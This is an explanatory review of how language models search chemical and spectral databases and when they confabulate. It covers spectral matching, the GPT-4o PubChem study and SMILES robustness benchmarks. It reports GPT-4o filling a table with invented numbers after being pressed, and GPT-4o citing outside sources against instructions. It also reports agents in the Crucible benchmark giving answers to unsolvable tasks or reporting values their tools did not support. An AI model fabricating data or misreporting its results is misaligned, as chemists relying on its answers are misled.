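# Language models that look up chemical and spectral databases: when their answers are reliable and when they confabulate

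## How spectral databases are searched and how a language model uses the result

Chemists identify unknown substances largely by comparing them with known ones. They measure the sample's spectrum, search a library for the known compound with the closest spectrum, and look that compound up in a chemical database. Some now use a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to write the search and describe the result in prose. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program fetches records or passages and adds them to the language model's input before the model answers.

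A language model can also answer without a database, using what it learned in training. This parametric memory tends to be good for well-known compounds such as aspirin and poor for compounds that few people have written about. When the model lacks the information, it often answers anyway. The result is a confabulation, a fluent and specific statement that neither the retrieved evidence nor the facts support. Retrieval adds a record to the model's input but doesn't force the model to use it, and readers can't tell from the wording whether a sentence is based on the record, on memory, or on nothing.

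### What a spectrum records and what the databases hold

In a search, a spectrum is a list of positions, each with an intensity. In tandem mass spectrometry (MS/MS), an instrument gives molecules an electric charge, selects the ions of one mass (the precursor), breaks them up, and records the mass-to-charge ratio (m/z) and abundance of each fragment. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) records the radio frequencies at which atomic nuclei respond in a strong magnetic field, and each frequency depends on nearby atoms. Infrared spectroscopy records which frequencies of infrared light a molecule's bonds absorb as they vibrate. Raman spectroscopy detects vibrations from small energy shifts in the laser light that the molecule scatters.

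Mass spectra are especially hard to interpret without a reference. Asher, Stienstra and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Depend on Specialist Tools*, contrast them with NMR spectra, where the contributions of neighbouring groups roughly add up, so a chemist can work back from peaks to pieces of the molecule. Fragmentation follows no such simple rule, because charges migrate, atoms rearrange, several breakdown routes compete, and the outcome varies with the instrument. The standard method is therefore library matching, which ranks the compounds in a library by how closely their reference spectra resemble the measured one.

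PubChem, which the US National Library of Medicine runs, is mainly a database of structures. One collection archives each substance as its depositor submitted it, and another holds the unique structures that PubChem extracts from those submissions (Kim, 2021, *Exploring Chemical Information in PubChem*). *PubChem 2025 update* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 322 million substances in the first collection and 119 million compounds in the second. The *PubChem CID-SMILES topology classification snapshot*, a data set from April 2026, has 123,853,571 compounds. Many of these records contain little measured data. In 2021 PubChem had a measured log P (how a compound divides between octanol and water, a rough guide to how well it dissolves in fat) for only about 26,000 compounds. For more than 90% of compounds it offered a computed value instead.

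Spectral libraries are far smaller, because someone has to obtain and measure each compound. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, publishes two commercial libraries, one of tandem spectra and an older one of electron-ionization spectra. Electron ionization is a harsher method that breaks molecules without first selecting a precursor. MassBank is open, and Neumann, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *MassBank*, count contributors from 53 institutions and groups. GNPS, also open, combines outside libraries with spectra from its own community. The figure for its size comes from an audit by a consultancy, Tesseract Academy's *The register that publishes its own contradiction* (2026).

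| Collection | Compounds | Spectra |
|---|---|---|
| PubChem, April 2026 | 123,853,571 | mainly structures |
| NIST electron-ionization library, 2026 | 382,180 | 431,277 |
| NIST tandem library, 2026 | 68,635 | 3.2 million |
| MassBank, release 2025.05.1 | 18,529 | 119,845 |
| GNPS, August 2026 | – | 2,091,754 |

Spectral libraries are growing. NIST's tandem library has a third more compounds than its 2023 edition, MassBank (2025) added more than 10,000 spectra in a single October release, and *MSnLib*, a newer open library, covers 30,008 compounds. Most libraries still fit Asher and colleagues' rule of thumb of 10⁴ to 10⁵ distinct structures, compared with roughly 10⁸ in PubChem. PubChem lists about 1,800 compounds for each one in NIST's tandem library. The electron-ionization library and METLIN are larger than that rule suggests. Neumann and colleagues put METLIN at more than 931,000 compounds,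 which would still cover less than 1% of PubChem. METLIN also restricts bulk downloads, according to *De Novo Structure Prediction from Tandem Mass Spectra* (Schneider, Kholmanskikh and colleagues, 2026).

Large spectrum counts can hide this gap. NIST's 3.2 million tandem spectra average about 47 per compound, taken at different energies and from different precursor ions. The extra spectra help a search find a compound under varied conditions, but only if the compound is in the library. Pooling collections also helps less than one might hope. The benchmark *MassSpecGym* (2024) combined MassBank, GNPS and a third open repository with new in-house measurements, and Schneider and colleagues count about 29,000 distinct molecules in it.

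The ratio to PubChem probably overstates the practical problem, since most of PubChem's compounds are unlikely to turn up in a blood or water sample. A better measure is the share of spectra from real samples that have a confident match. Schneider and colleagues put that share at 2 to 13%, depending on the library and the criteria. In 2015 it was 1.8%.

Some records also have more trustworthy labels than others. *Curation of Mass Spectrometry Reference Data for Improved Identification and Dereplication* distinguishes GNPS's reference collections from its crowd-sourced library, which gets less curation. Two of the component libraries that GNPS lists take their labels from earlier matches, so a new match to one of their records depends on the earlier match being correct. Software labeled one of these libraries by automatically matching public data against compound databases. The other consists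 of 5,763 high-confidence matches to an older NIST library.

### Ways to search

The simplest search is by name. Searching PubChem for "losartan", a blood-pressure drug, returns record 3961 as the best hit. Kim's walk-through starts with a name search because looking up one fact about one named chemical is the most common use of the database. But a name search depends on the names listed in a record, and a newly found compound may have no common name.

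In a structure search, the user doesn't name the molecule but draws it or types it in SMILES, a notation that writes a structure as a line of text, with letters for atoms, parentheses for branches, and hydrogens usually left out. Ethanol, which has two carbons and an oxygen in a row, can be written as CCO starting from the carbon end, OCC starting from the oxygen, or C(O)C starting from the middle carbon with the oxygen as a branch. All three are valid, but a plain text comparison would treat them as different. Chemistry software therefore converts each string into a graph of atoms and bonds, then writes the graph out by fixed rules to produce a single canonical SMILES, here CCO. These rules differ somewhat between programs, so a string is canonical only within one program. Language models receive the text rather than the graph, and they have trouble when a molecule's SMILES is rewritten.

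The InChIKey is a fixed-length identifier that software computes from the structure under a common international standard. Ethanol's is LFQSCWFLJHTTHZ-UHFFFAOYSA-N, whichever SMILES it is computed from. The first 14 characters encode which atoms connect to which. The second block covers stereochemistry (the arrangement of the atoms in space) among other things, and the last letter records protonation. Two keys are quick to compare, and even a partial match is informative, although nobody can read a structure from the key itself. Asher and colleagues count an identification as correct when the first 14 characters match, because MS/MS alone cannot distinguish molecules that differ only in spatial arrangement.

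Sometimes the exact molecule is not what the chemist wants. A substructure search returns every compound that contains a given fragment, say a benzene ring with a carbon-oxygen double bond attached. A similarity search returns compounds that resemble the query overall. For that, software turns each molecule into a fingerprint, a row of bits in which each bit stands for some structural feature, and compares two fingerprints with the Tanimoto coefficient:

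Tanimoto = c / (a + b − c)

Here a and b are the numbers of bits switched on in each fingerprint, and c is the number switched on in both. If the query has 50 bits on, a candidate has 48, and they share 46, the coefficient is 46 / 52, or 0.88. PubChem's default cut-off is 0.9, so the search would narrowly exclude this candidate. The user can lower the cut-off to 0.85 to get more hits, but the added hits will be less similar to the query. Even a coefficient of 1 does not prove that two molecules are identical. Schneider and colleagues give the example of L-DOPA and D-DOPA, mirror-image molecules with different biological roles that the coefficient cannot distinguish.

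The remaining way in is the spectrum itself. The usual score is the cosine similarity. With qᵢ as the intensity of the query at position i and rᵢ as the intensity of the reference record there (zero where a peak is missing):

cosine = Σ qᵢrᵢ / ( √Σ qᵢ² × √Σ rᵢ² )

The numerator grows when both spectra have strong peaks in the same places, and the denominator corrects for differences in overall intensity. Identical patterns score 1 and patterns with no peak in common score 0. Two peaks count as being in the same place if their positions match within a small tolerance.

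### One match, worked through

An unknown compound, benzophenone, gives peaks at masses 182, 105 and 77. These masses are real, but the intensities in this example are illustrative. Benzophenone is two benzene rings joined through a carbon-oxygen group. The peak at 182 is the whole molecule minus one electron, the one at 105 is a ring with the carbon-oxygen group still attached, and the one at 77 is the bare ring. Acetophenone has a methyl group in place of the second ring, so it also gives the peaks at 105 and 77, but the whole molecule has a mass of only 120.

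| m/z | Unknown | Benzophenone record | Acetophenone record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 105 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 120 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 182 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

For benzophenone, the numerator is 0.30 + 1.00 + 0.20 = 1.50 and the denominator is √1.52 × √1.50 = 1.51, so the score is 0.99. For acetophenone, the numerator is 0.48 + 1.00 = 1.48 and the denominator is √1.52 × √1.73 = 1.62, so the score is 0.91. The search correctly ranks benzophenone first.

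If the library has no benzophenone record, the search still returns a top match, acetophenone, with a score of 0.91. That looks like strong evidence to anyone who sees only the name and the score. The score is high because the two peaks that the compounds share carry most of the intensity, so the peak at 182, which rules out acetophenone, lowers the score very little.

A precursor-mass filter prevents this mistake. Before comparing any peaks, the program discards every record whose precursor mass differs from that of the unknown by more than a set tolerance. *When the cure turns toxic*, a case report on toxic plant alkaloids, reports using GNPS with a tolerance of 0.02 mass units. Acetophenone's precursor mass differs from the unknown's by 62 units, so the filter removes it and the search of this library correctly returns no match.

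The filter cannot remove isomers, which are molecules with the same atoms in a different arrangement and so the same mass. Modern instruments measure mass so precisely that in practice the choice is among isomers, as *Prefix-Tree Decoding for Predicting Mass Spectra from Molecules* (2023) points out. Some isomers fragment differently, but the three dihydroxybenzenes, which differ only in where two OH groups sit on a ring, give nearly indistinguishable mass spectra, according to Schneider and colleagues. Infrared spectroscopy can pick out one of the three because its neighbouring OH groups form a hydrogen bond that changes the absorption.

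A score threshold is the other common safeguard, but it can reject correct matches as well as wrong ones. The alkaloid study required a cosine of at least 0.6, which acetophenone easily exceeds. A threshold of 0.95 would reject it. But suppose the chemist had fragmented the benzophenone ions at a higher energy, so that the smallest fragment dominated, with intensities of 1.0 at 77, 0.5 at 105 and 0.05 at 182. That spectrum scores only 0.75 against the correct record and 0.88 against acetophenone, so acetophenone would rank first even with benzophenone in the library. The 0.95 threshold would reject both.

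Nor does a threshold carry over from one program to another. Some take the square root of each intensity first, to give small peaks more weight. Do that to the original spectrum and acetophenone drops from 0.91 to 0.83, while benzophenone stays near 1. The alkaloid study also demanded at least six matching fragments, a sensible guard for rich spectra that would reject every candidate for a molecule with three peaks. (To estimate how many accepted matches are false, chemists can search against decoy spectra.)

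### From question to answer

When a language model runs this search, it is one of several steps. For example, a chemist might supply the spectrum and ask what the compound is and what its melting point is.

The model first has to write a query. A spectral library query needs a peak list, a precursor mass and a tolerance, and a PubChem query needs a name or a structure. If the model leaves out the precursor mass, acetophenone becomes a candidate again. If it writes the SMILES with a ring missing, PubChem will return a valid record for a different molecule, with no error message. The model may also be unable to run the search. *Evaluation of search-enabled pretrained Large Language Models on retrieval tasks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o failed to carry out a PubChem substructure search from a SMILES string. GPT-4o instead told the user how to do the search, and attempts at a better prompt led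 it to write code that made up data unrelated to PubChem's.

The most common problem when the search runs is that the database lacks the right record. Without a filter, the search then returns the nearest one instead. Faulty records can also make a search miss a compound that is in the database. Tesseract Academy found 113,458 GNPS records, about 7% of those it could check, whose stated precursor mass does not fit their stated molecular mass and ion type. If the precursor mass is the wrong value, a mass filter will discard the correct record. A search can also fail for technical reasons such as a timeout. If the program passes on an empty result without an explanation, a model may report that the database has no such compound even though the search was never completed.

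Next, the program selects which records to pass to the model. A search can return hundreds of hits, and the program usually passes on only a handful, so the model may never receive a correct record that ranks eleventh. The program can also leave out part of a record. Kim notes that PubChem's summary pages often display only the first few rows of a long table until the user opens the full view, so a program that reads the page as displayed misses the rest. Kim also advises checking all the relevant sources on a page, since they do not always agree. A program that keeps only the first source hides any disagreement from the model.

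Last, the model writes the answer. It may misread the record, rely on its training instead of the record, or add a boiling point that no record contained. More subtly, it may omit qualifications. *AI redefines mass spectrometry chemicals identification* describes a GNPS result as a best match with a score, which the user still has to check against retention time, the time the compound took to pass through the separation column. If the model reports only the compound's name, the reader cannot tell that the match still needs checking. The model may also present a computed log P from PubChem as though someone had measured it.

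Small failure rates add up over the four steps. If each step worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four would work only 81% of the time. The share of correct answers could be higher, because a model may still produce the right answer from its training when the search fails.

### Supported and correct

That possibility is why an answer needs two separate judgements. An answer is supported if its claims follow from the retrieved evidence. It is correct if its claims are true. Benzophenone melts at about 48 °C, and a question about its melting point can end in any of four ways:

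| What the search returned | What the model wrote | Supported? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benzophenone's record, with 48 °C | 48 °C | yes | yes |
| Benzophenone's record, with a typing error: 84 °C | 84 °C | yes | no |
| Nothing | 48 °C, from memory | no | yes |
| Nothing | 61 °C | no | no |

The last row is a confabulation. The row above it is easy to overlook because a test that checks only the final number will wrongly count it as a success for the database. Benzophenone is a textbook compound, and the same system with the same broken search would have little to draw on for a molecule that appears in no textbook. When the search returns nothing, the supported response is to abstain by saying that the evidence does not settle the question.

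Errors like the one in the second row occur in real collections. GNPS computes an InChIKey from each of two structure fields that the depositor filled in, so the two keys in a record can disagree. Tesseract Academy compared the keys in about 1.5 million records and found that 99% of the pairs agreed. In one library of bile acids, however, they disagreed in 2,977 of 5,008 records. Stereochemistry matters a great deal for bile acids. Chenodeoxycholic and ursodeoxycholic acid, for example, differ only in the direction in which one OH group points. The audit does not establish how many of the mismatched records are wrongly labeled, since one field may leave out the stereochemistry. But a model that accurately reports one field can still name the wrong acid, even though the record supports its answer.

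Whether an answer is supported also depends on how strong its claim is. The alkaloid study classed its library matches as Level 2 on the Metabolomics Standards Initiative's widely used scale, which means putative annotations based on spectral similarity. By that standard, a score of 0.99 and a matching precursor mass support the statement that benzophenone is the best match in the library, but not, by themselves, the statement that the sample contains it. To confirm that, a chemist would normally run pure benzophenone on the same instrument and compare the two results.

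## GPT-4o asked to answer only from PubChem

The simplest way to try to get supported answers from a model is to tell it to use only one database. Ash Sze and Soha Hassoun of Tufts University did this with GPT-4o in *Evaluation of search-enabled pretrained Large Language Models on retrieval tasks*, published in March 2025. The study's repository, beepoduck's *PubChem-LLM-Retrieval*, links to a preprint from August 2024, so some of the tests are probably more than two years old. The study covers only eight tasks and one model, which OpenAI has since replaced, but it is still useful because it compares asking the model for an answer in prose with asking it for a query that fetches the answer, using the same tasks for both.

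GPT-4o could search the web, but a web search finds existing pages, and many PubChem results aren't on any page. For example, PubChem computes a list of every compound that resembles losartan when a chemist asks for it. A model that can only read web pages has to find a page that someone has written about the question or answer from memory.

### Eight tasks and two reference answers

The tasks come from Kim's step-by-step guide to PubChem's website. Sze and Hassoun condensed each set of steps into one request, such as "Based only on information from PubChem, find stereoisomers and isotopomers of valsartan" (versions of the drug with a different spatial arrangement of atoms or different isotopes). They then tried to improve the request by adding definitions or changing the wording. "Show" and "list" tended to work better than "analyze" and "retrieve", which often led to different information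 or to code that did not work.

The study's "gold" answer came from following Kim's steps on the website. Its "silver" answer came from PUG-REST, PubChem's interface for programs, where opening a web address (URL) that contains the query returns the data. Sze and Hassoun compared GPT-4o's prose with the gold answer and the URLs it wrote with the silver answer.

| Task | Prose answer | Generated URL | Silver matches gold? |
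|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Genes and proteins that interact with losartan | partial | not applicable | no silver answer |
| 2. Drug-like compounds similar to losartan (2-D) | wrong | correct | partly |
| 3. Compounds similar to losartan (3-D) | wrong | correct | yes |
| 4. Test results for compounds containing a given fragment | sent user to the website | correct | partly |
| 5. Drugs that target a given gene | partial, 7 of 14 | faulty | no silver answer |
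| 6. Test results for chemicals tried against a protein | partial | not applicable | partly |
| 7. Compounds in a given class | wrong | not applicable | no silver answer |
| 8. Stereoisomers and isotopomers of valsartan | wrong | faulty | yes |

GPT-4o's prose never gave the full gold answer. Three responses were partial, four were wrong, and one referred the user to PubChem.

### What the wrong answers looked like

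In task 2, the website returns compounds whose fingerprints resemble losartan's and then filters them by Lipinski's rule of five, a rule of thumb for whether a molecule could work as a pill. GPT-4o's list included candesartan and irbesartan, and nothing on it matched the gold answer. It had also read "losartan" as including the drug's salts. When Sze and Hassoun ruled those out, it answered candesartan, irbesartan and valsartan, which was still wrong. All three are well-known blood-pressure drugs from losartan's family, and a pharmacist might well name them if asked for something similar to losartan. One would expect the same answer from a model that drew on text about losartan instead of PubChem's fingerprints, but Sze and Hassoun did not establish where the names came from.

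Task 3 is even less suited to an answer from text. Kim explains that PubChem compares two molecules using up to ten computed 3-D shapes of each, and counts them as similar if any pair of shapes scores at least 0.80 for overall shape and 0.50 for the placement of chemical features. GPT-4o's list had none of the 28 gold compounds. It included candesartan and olmesartan, but gave the wrong PubChem record number for each. A reader would normally take a record number as a sign that the model had opened the record.

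The partial answers are harder to notice, because someone who receives seven drugs in task 5 cannot tell that seven more are missing. Sze and Hassoun found no clear reason for GPT-4o's selection. In task 1, GPT-4o left out two liver enzymes, cytochrome P450 2C19 and 2C8, and added "plasma renin activity", which is a laboratory measurement, not a gene or protein.

GPT-4o also cited Wikipedia in tasks 1, 5 and 6, despite the instruction to use only PubChem. When the researchers repeated the instruction more firmly in task 1, the new answers still relied on outside sources and differed more from the gold list. The instruction was part of the prompt and did not restrict which sites the search tool could reach.

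### From directions to invented numbers

Task 4 was the substructure search that GPT-4o could not run. It asked for test results for compounds containing a fragment of losartan made up of two benzene rings and a nitrogen-rich ring. GPT-4o first replied with directions for the website and a description of the kinds of data to expect. This reply did not match the gold answer, but it was arguably the best of the eight because it told the user how to get the real data. When Sze and Hassoun revised the prompt to get the data itself, GPT-4o wrote code that filled a table with made-up numbers.

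Pressing could plausibly have this effect because a second request for the table gives the model no new data but indicates that the user did not want directions. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, which tend to favor responses that do what the user asked. GPT-4o had also already named the columns, including assay number, outcome and concentration, so only the values were missing.

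Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o used placeholder numbers, as programmers routinely do in example code. The study describes the data as "hypothetical" in one place and as a hallucination in another, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o labeled the numbers as placeholders. The table was a confabulation unless GPT-4o did label them, in which case it was useless but not misleading.

One instance is weak evidence about the effect of pressing the model. Sze and Hassoun report no repeated runs, and the original prompt might also have produced an invented table on another try. Rewording the prompt brought no real improvement in the other seven tasks, but Sze and Hassoun describe no other invented data set. To separate the effect of pressing from chance, someone would have to run both prompts many times and count the fabrications.

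*Crucible* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on chemistry tasks, includes seven molecular-design tasks that have no solution. Agents submitted a molecule anyway in 90 of 98 attempts, sometimes after concluding that they could not satisfy a constraint. This suggests that models often give an answer even when they have worked out that they can't meet the requirements. The benchmark doesn't test whether a second, more insistent request makes this more likely, and the abstention experiments discussed later mostly vary the evidence rather than the pressure to answer.

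A program can also make it easier for the model not to answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Enable Scalable Chemical Source Classification in Metabolomics Workflows* describes chemsource, which sorts compounds by origin using text from Wikipedia or PubMed abstracts. If chemsource finds no text under a compound's name or its top five synonyms, it labels the compound INFO instead of asking the model to guess.

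### Asking for the query instead

GPT-4o did better when Sze and Hassoun asked it to write the URL and let PubChem supply the data. In the study's results table, three of the five URLs it generated, those for tasks 2, 3 and 4, gave the silver answer. The introduction and discussion also give three out of five, but a sentence in the results section gives four correct URLs and three faulty ones. Prompting may explain the discrepancy. According to the methods section, GPT-4o got task 5 right only when given PubChem's whole link template, and task 8 only when given the exact operation name, "fast identity search". The score therefore depends on how much help the prompt gives. The total of five is also debatable, because the table lists task 5 as having no programmatic method.

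A query has the advantage that other people can check it. *PubChem Database*, Remote OpenClaw's copy of instructions that Google DeepMind wrote for AI agents, includes the sample query `compound/cid/2244/xrefs/PatentID/JSON`, which retrieves the patents linked to compound 2244, aspirin. A chemist can confirm that 2244 is the right compound and rerun the query, and any data returned comes from PubChem. PubChem normally returns an error if the model garbles the query, but no error message appears if the model names candesartan in a paragraph of prose.

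Programs can also act on these errors. *MetaboT* (2025) describes a system that turns questions about metabolomics data into SPARQL, a query language for linked records, and has the model rewrite any query that fails. The system in *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata* (2026) returns syntax errors to the model, which gets up to two attempts to correct them. Queries in SQL, the most common database language, can also produce visible errors when they fail.

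But a query can run without errors and still be wrong, like the one in the earlier example whose SMILES was missing a ring. The only way to notice is to read the query or compare its results with a known answer. *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata* therefore compares query output with reference results for 21 questions developed with domain experts, as well as counting the queries that run.

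The three-out-of-five score somewhat overstates how well the URLs did, because Sze and Hassoun judged the URLs against the silver answers and the prose against the gold ones. Silver fully matched gold only in tasks 3 and 8, and the URL for task 8 was faulty, so task 3 was the only one of the eight in which GPT-4o's URL returned what the website returned. In task 2, the URL produced a longer list that included the gold compounds, because the programmatic filter was broader. Tasks 2 and 4 also took several steps, because the first URL starts a search and returns a key that the user has to paste into the next one.

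Much of this gap is unrelated to language models, because with the interfaces as they were, even a flawless PUG-REST user could have matched the gold answer in only two tasks. The gold answers also depend on choices that are easy to miss, so two careful chemists could well end up with different lists. Kim notes that a structure search on the website stops at 1,000 hits unless the user ticks "Search All". A search for "type 1 angiotensin II receptor" in quotation marks misses records containing "angiotensin II receptor type 1".

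### Agents that run their own queries

In the 2025 study, a person had to try out the URLs. Agents can now run queries themselves, even with the same model. *Large Language Model Agent for Modular Task Execution in Drug Discovery* describes AgentD, which mainly uses GPT-4o and has tools that query UniProt, a protein database, and ChEMBL, a database of biologically active molecules. Anthropic also offers direct access to ChEMBL, as *Using the ChEMBL Connector in Claude* explains. Sze and Hassoun had also listed the lack of RDKit, a standard chemistry toolkit, among GPT-4o's limitations. Blopig, a research blog, reports that OpenAI has since added RDKit to ChatGPT's Python environment.

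Google DeepMind announced its Cheminformatics Skills on November 3, 2026, in *Agentic Cheminformatics with Google Antigravity*, a post by Tsangalidou, Zhang and colleagues (2026). A skill is a set of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent reads before it starts a task. According to Park's (2026) detailed Korean summary, *Google, Antigravity용 Cheminformatics Skills 출시*, the language model plans the work, explores databases and reasons about the results, while RDKit and similar tools do the molecular calculations and connectors to ChEMBL and PubChem supply data.

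In the demonstration, an agent searched papers and patents for compounds related to two lung-cancer drugs, crizotinib and lorlatinib. It fetched thousands within minutes, removed irrelevant ones such as solvents, and recorded its sources in a report. It then predicted potency and proposed new molecules. The whole process took about an hour, whereas this work usually takes days.

The potency predictions were much weaker than the retrieval might suggest. Park reads four R² values off the screen, 0.38, 0.26, 0.20 and −0.16, each from only 15 to 17 compounds held back for testing. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative value means guessing the average would have worked better. So a compound in the report may have a reliable source even though very little evidence supports its predicted potency. The post presents the designs as hypotheses for the laboratory to test.

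Google DeepMind's instructions for PubChem address several of the problems in the 2025 study. The copy at Remote OpenClaw has commands for similarity searches, substructure searches and protein interactions, which cover much of tasks 1 to 4. The agent must use the supplied script, which saves each result to a file, and must check remembered facts against PubChem when the database can answer a user's question. The companion file for ChEMBL, Google DeepMind's *chembl-database* (2026), forbids the agent to write its own requests. The supplied script retries after network errors, which should make a failed connection less likely to be mistaken for an empty result.

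Like "only from PubChem", these rules are instructions that a model can fail to follow, but a lookup now leaves a file that the user can compare with the answer. One suggested fallback, trying the neutral parent compound when a search for a salt fails, needs particular care. It may find a genuine and useful record, but the salt and its parent can have different melting points, so the answer is supported only if it mentions the substitution.

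The natural next test would be to rerun the eight PubChem tasks with current agents. The closest recent results come from biology. *LABBench2* (2026) includes DbQA2, a set of questions about obscure database entries, chosen so that models cannot easily answer from training. According to the *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026), four models averaged 3.13% when they answered directly and 27.60% when they worked through Bioinfoysis, an agent that queries the databases, so nearly three-quarters of the answers were still wrong with the agent.

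When *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) gave GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4 retrieved scientific literature for an earlier set of database questions, accuracy fell slightly, by 2.3 points for GPT-4o and 1.3 points for GPT-5.4. GPT-4o had a similar problem with PubChem, where it could read about the compounds but could not run the search.

*Crucible* compared seven models' chemistry scores with and without tools, and every model scored at least twice as high with them. But the agents sometimes ignored the tools' output. After a tool rejected four of its eight planned calculations, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported values that its calculations did not support. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next ranked a candidate first even though a tool had flagged its molecular formula, placing it ahead of a candidate with the correct formula. Both problems were visible in the tool output, but a chemist who read only the final answer could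 have missed them.

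## Molecules written as SMILES: when a rewritten string breaks the search

Even when an agent can run structure searches, the results depend on the structure it submits, usually as a SMILES string. A program that compares these strings as text can miss the right molecule or return the wrong one, because very different strings can represent the same molecule and a small change to a string can make it represent another.

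### One molecule, many strings

The first four strings below all represent nicotinamide, a form of vitamin B3, and come from *MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026). The last two represent different molecules.

| String | Molecule | Difference from the first string |
|---|---|---|
| `NC(=O)c1cccnc1` | nicotinamide | – |
| `NC(=O)C1=CC=CN=C1` | nicotinamide | Kekulé form, with alternating single and double ring bonds |
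| `c1(cccnc1)C(N)=O` | nicotinamide | atoms in another order |
| `NC(=O)c8cccnc8` | nicotinamide | ring labeled 8 instead of 1 |
| `NC(=O)c1ccccc1` | benzamide | one letter, a carbon for a nitrogen |
| `NC(=O)c1ccncc1` | isonicotinamide | ring nitrogen one place earlier |

Benzamide's string is closer to the first one, as text, than nicotinamide's own Kekulé form is.

Mirror-image molecules can also differ by one character. L-alanine, the form found in proteins, is `C[C@H](N)C(=O)O`, and D-alanine is `C[C@@H](N)C(=O)O`. Viewed from the preceding atom, the other neighbors, in the order the string lists them, run counterclockwise for `@` and clockwise for `@@`. Listing them in a different order can therefore change the sign, so `C[C@@H](C(=O)O)N` is also L-alanine. The sign is easy to get wrong, and a table in *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (Raja, Morris and Chai, 2026)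 gives the D-alanine string for L-alanine, although the systematic name in the same table is correct.

Differences in notation are common in real data. Kikuchi, Yoshikai and colleagues (2025) used RDKit to rewrite the SMILES in 22,776 records from six widely used data sets without changing the molecules (*Molecular notation can act as a shortcut in AI benchmark evaluation*). The text changed in 58.7% of the records, and the share ranged from 2.8% in one data set to 100% in another. An exact text search for the RDKit version would have missed every record whose text changed.

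### Searching for a rewritten string

Many retrieval systems compare embeddings instead of the text itself. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text. For example, the system described in *Agentic Mixture-of-Workflows for Multi-Modal Chemical Search* (2025) stores each molecule as 768 numbers and returns the molecules whose numbers are closest to the query's. This would solve the problem if the model gave equivalent strings nearly the same numbers.

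Ganeeva, Khrabrov and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chemical LLM robustness to molecular representations*, tested whether 12 models could match a molecule to a rewritten version of its SMILES string. For each of two collections, they rewrote every molecule's string, used each original string as a query, and checked whether the closest match was the rewritten string for the same molecule. The first collection was the ChEBI-20 test set, which has about 3,300 varied molecules with text descriptions. The second, Isomers, has 918 molecules with the same formula, C₉H₁₂N₂O.

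The nicotinamide table shows three of the rewritings, which used Kekulé form, a random atom order and a new ring number. Another converted each string to RDKit's canonical form, which often differed from the original. The last wrote out every hydrogen, changing ethanol from `CCO` to `[H]OC([H])([H])C([H])([H])[H]`.

The scores below are top-1 accuracy, top-5 accuracy and mean reciprocal rank, all in percent. Mean reciprocal rank averages one divided by the position of the right answer, so second place counts as 50% and tenth place as 10%.

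| Rewriting | Text+Chem T5, ChEBI-20 | nach0, ChEBI-20 | PubChemDeBERTa, ChEBI-20 | ZINC-GPT, ChEBI-20 | nach0, Isomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ring numbers | 96.7 / 99.8 / 98.2 | 92.4 / 98.7 / 95.1 | 96.4 / 99.5 / 97.9 | 75.3 / 85.0 / 80.1 | 61.8 / 80.0 / 70.5 |
| Kekulé form | 76.8 / 92.0 / 83.8 | 72.0 / 86.7 / 78.9 | 53.6 / 73.2 / 62.9 | 35.1 / 48.5 / 41.7 | 39.5 / 62.2 / 50.6 |
| RDKit canonical | 63.0 / 82.8 / 72.4 | 45.3 / 61.4 / 53.3 | 32.8 / 48.1 / 40.3 | 23.9 / 33.9 / 28.8 | 33.7 / 54.2 / 43.9 |
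| Random order | 46.9 / 74.2 / 59.3 | 24.5 / 44.6 / 34.2 | 22.3 / 39.2 / 30.5 | 6.6 / 12.7 / 10.2 | 14.4 / 33.6 / 24.6 |
| Added hydrogens | 5.5 / 10.9 / 8.6 | 2.7 / 5.3 / 4.7 | 2.2 / 4.3 / 3.6 | 0.9 / 1.6 / 1.5 | 0.7 / 2.9 / 2.8 |

Text+Chem T5 was one of the strongest models, yet after canonicalization the closest string belonged to a different molecule in 37% of its searches. With added hydrogens, no model got more than 6% right on ChEBI-20. Isomers was harder, probably because every wrong candidate has the same atoms as the right one. Text+Chem T5's top-1 accuracy after canonicalization fell to 36.9% there. (Its published mean reciprocal ranks for Isomers repeat the ChEBI-20 values and are impossibly high for its other scores, so the table shows nach0 instead.)

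The models seem to respond largely to how similar the strings look. Renumbering the rings changes few characters, while adding hydrogens roughly doubles the average string's length, from 79 characters to 153. SciFive, a model trained on biomedical text without any SMILES, had the highest top-1 accuracy for renumbered rings, 98.5%, so a high score on that test doesn't require any knowledge of chemistry. But text similarity isn't the whole explanation, because within each type of rewriting, the number of changed characters was only weakly related to how well a model described the molecule. Ganeeva and colleagues suspect that the hydrogens also cause trouble because training data almost always leave them out.

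Changing the distance measure did not solve the problem. For a second version of Text+Chem T5, switching to cosine similarity raised top-1 accuracy from 5.6% to 9.0% on SMILES strings with added hydrogens, but lowered it from 60.6% to 57.8% on canonicalized strings.

These models are small, with 6 million to 770 million parameters, and a larger one might produce better embeddings. But a collection of 3,300 molecules is easy to search. PubChem has more than 100 million, so a slightly misplaced embedding would have far more wrong neighbors there.

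Notation can also make a model look better than it is. Kikuchi and colleagues found that in ClinTox, a drug toxicity data set, all 96 records in a particular Kekulé notation belonged to the positive class. When they rewrote such records in the test set with lowercase ring atoms, leaving the molecules unchanged, the model's AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.663 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

### Larger general-purpose models

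Bartmann and colleagues tested 38 open-weight models, including large general-purpose ones. They asked the models to count features such as rings in a SMILES string, or to list the positions of the atoms involved. RDKit can compute the exact answers to these questions. The table shows the percent accuracy of three of the best models, first for counting and then for locating.

| Model | Canonical | Random order | Kekulé | Random order and Kekulé |
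|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, high reasoning effort | 49.5 / 47.2 | 47.2 / 43.6 | 42.5 / 36.5 | 41.7 / 28.9 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 38.0 / 38.5 | 39.2 / 37.5 | 36.5 / 25.6 | 27.5 / 20.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 37.6 / 34.6 | 38.5 / 33.8 | 33.6 / 18.9 | 28.7 / 14.4 |

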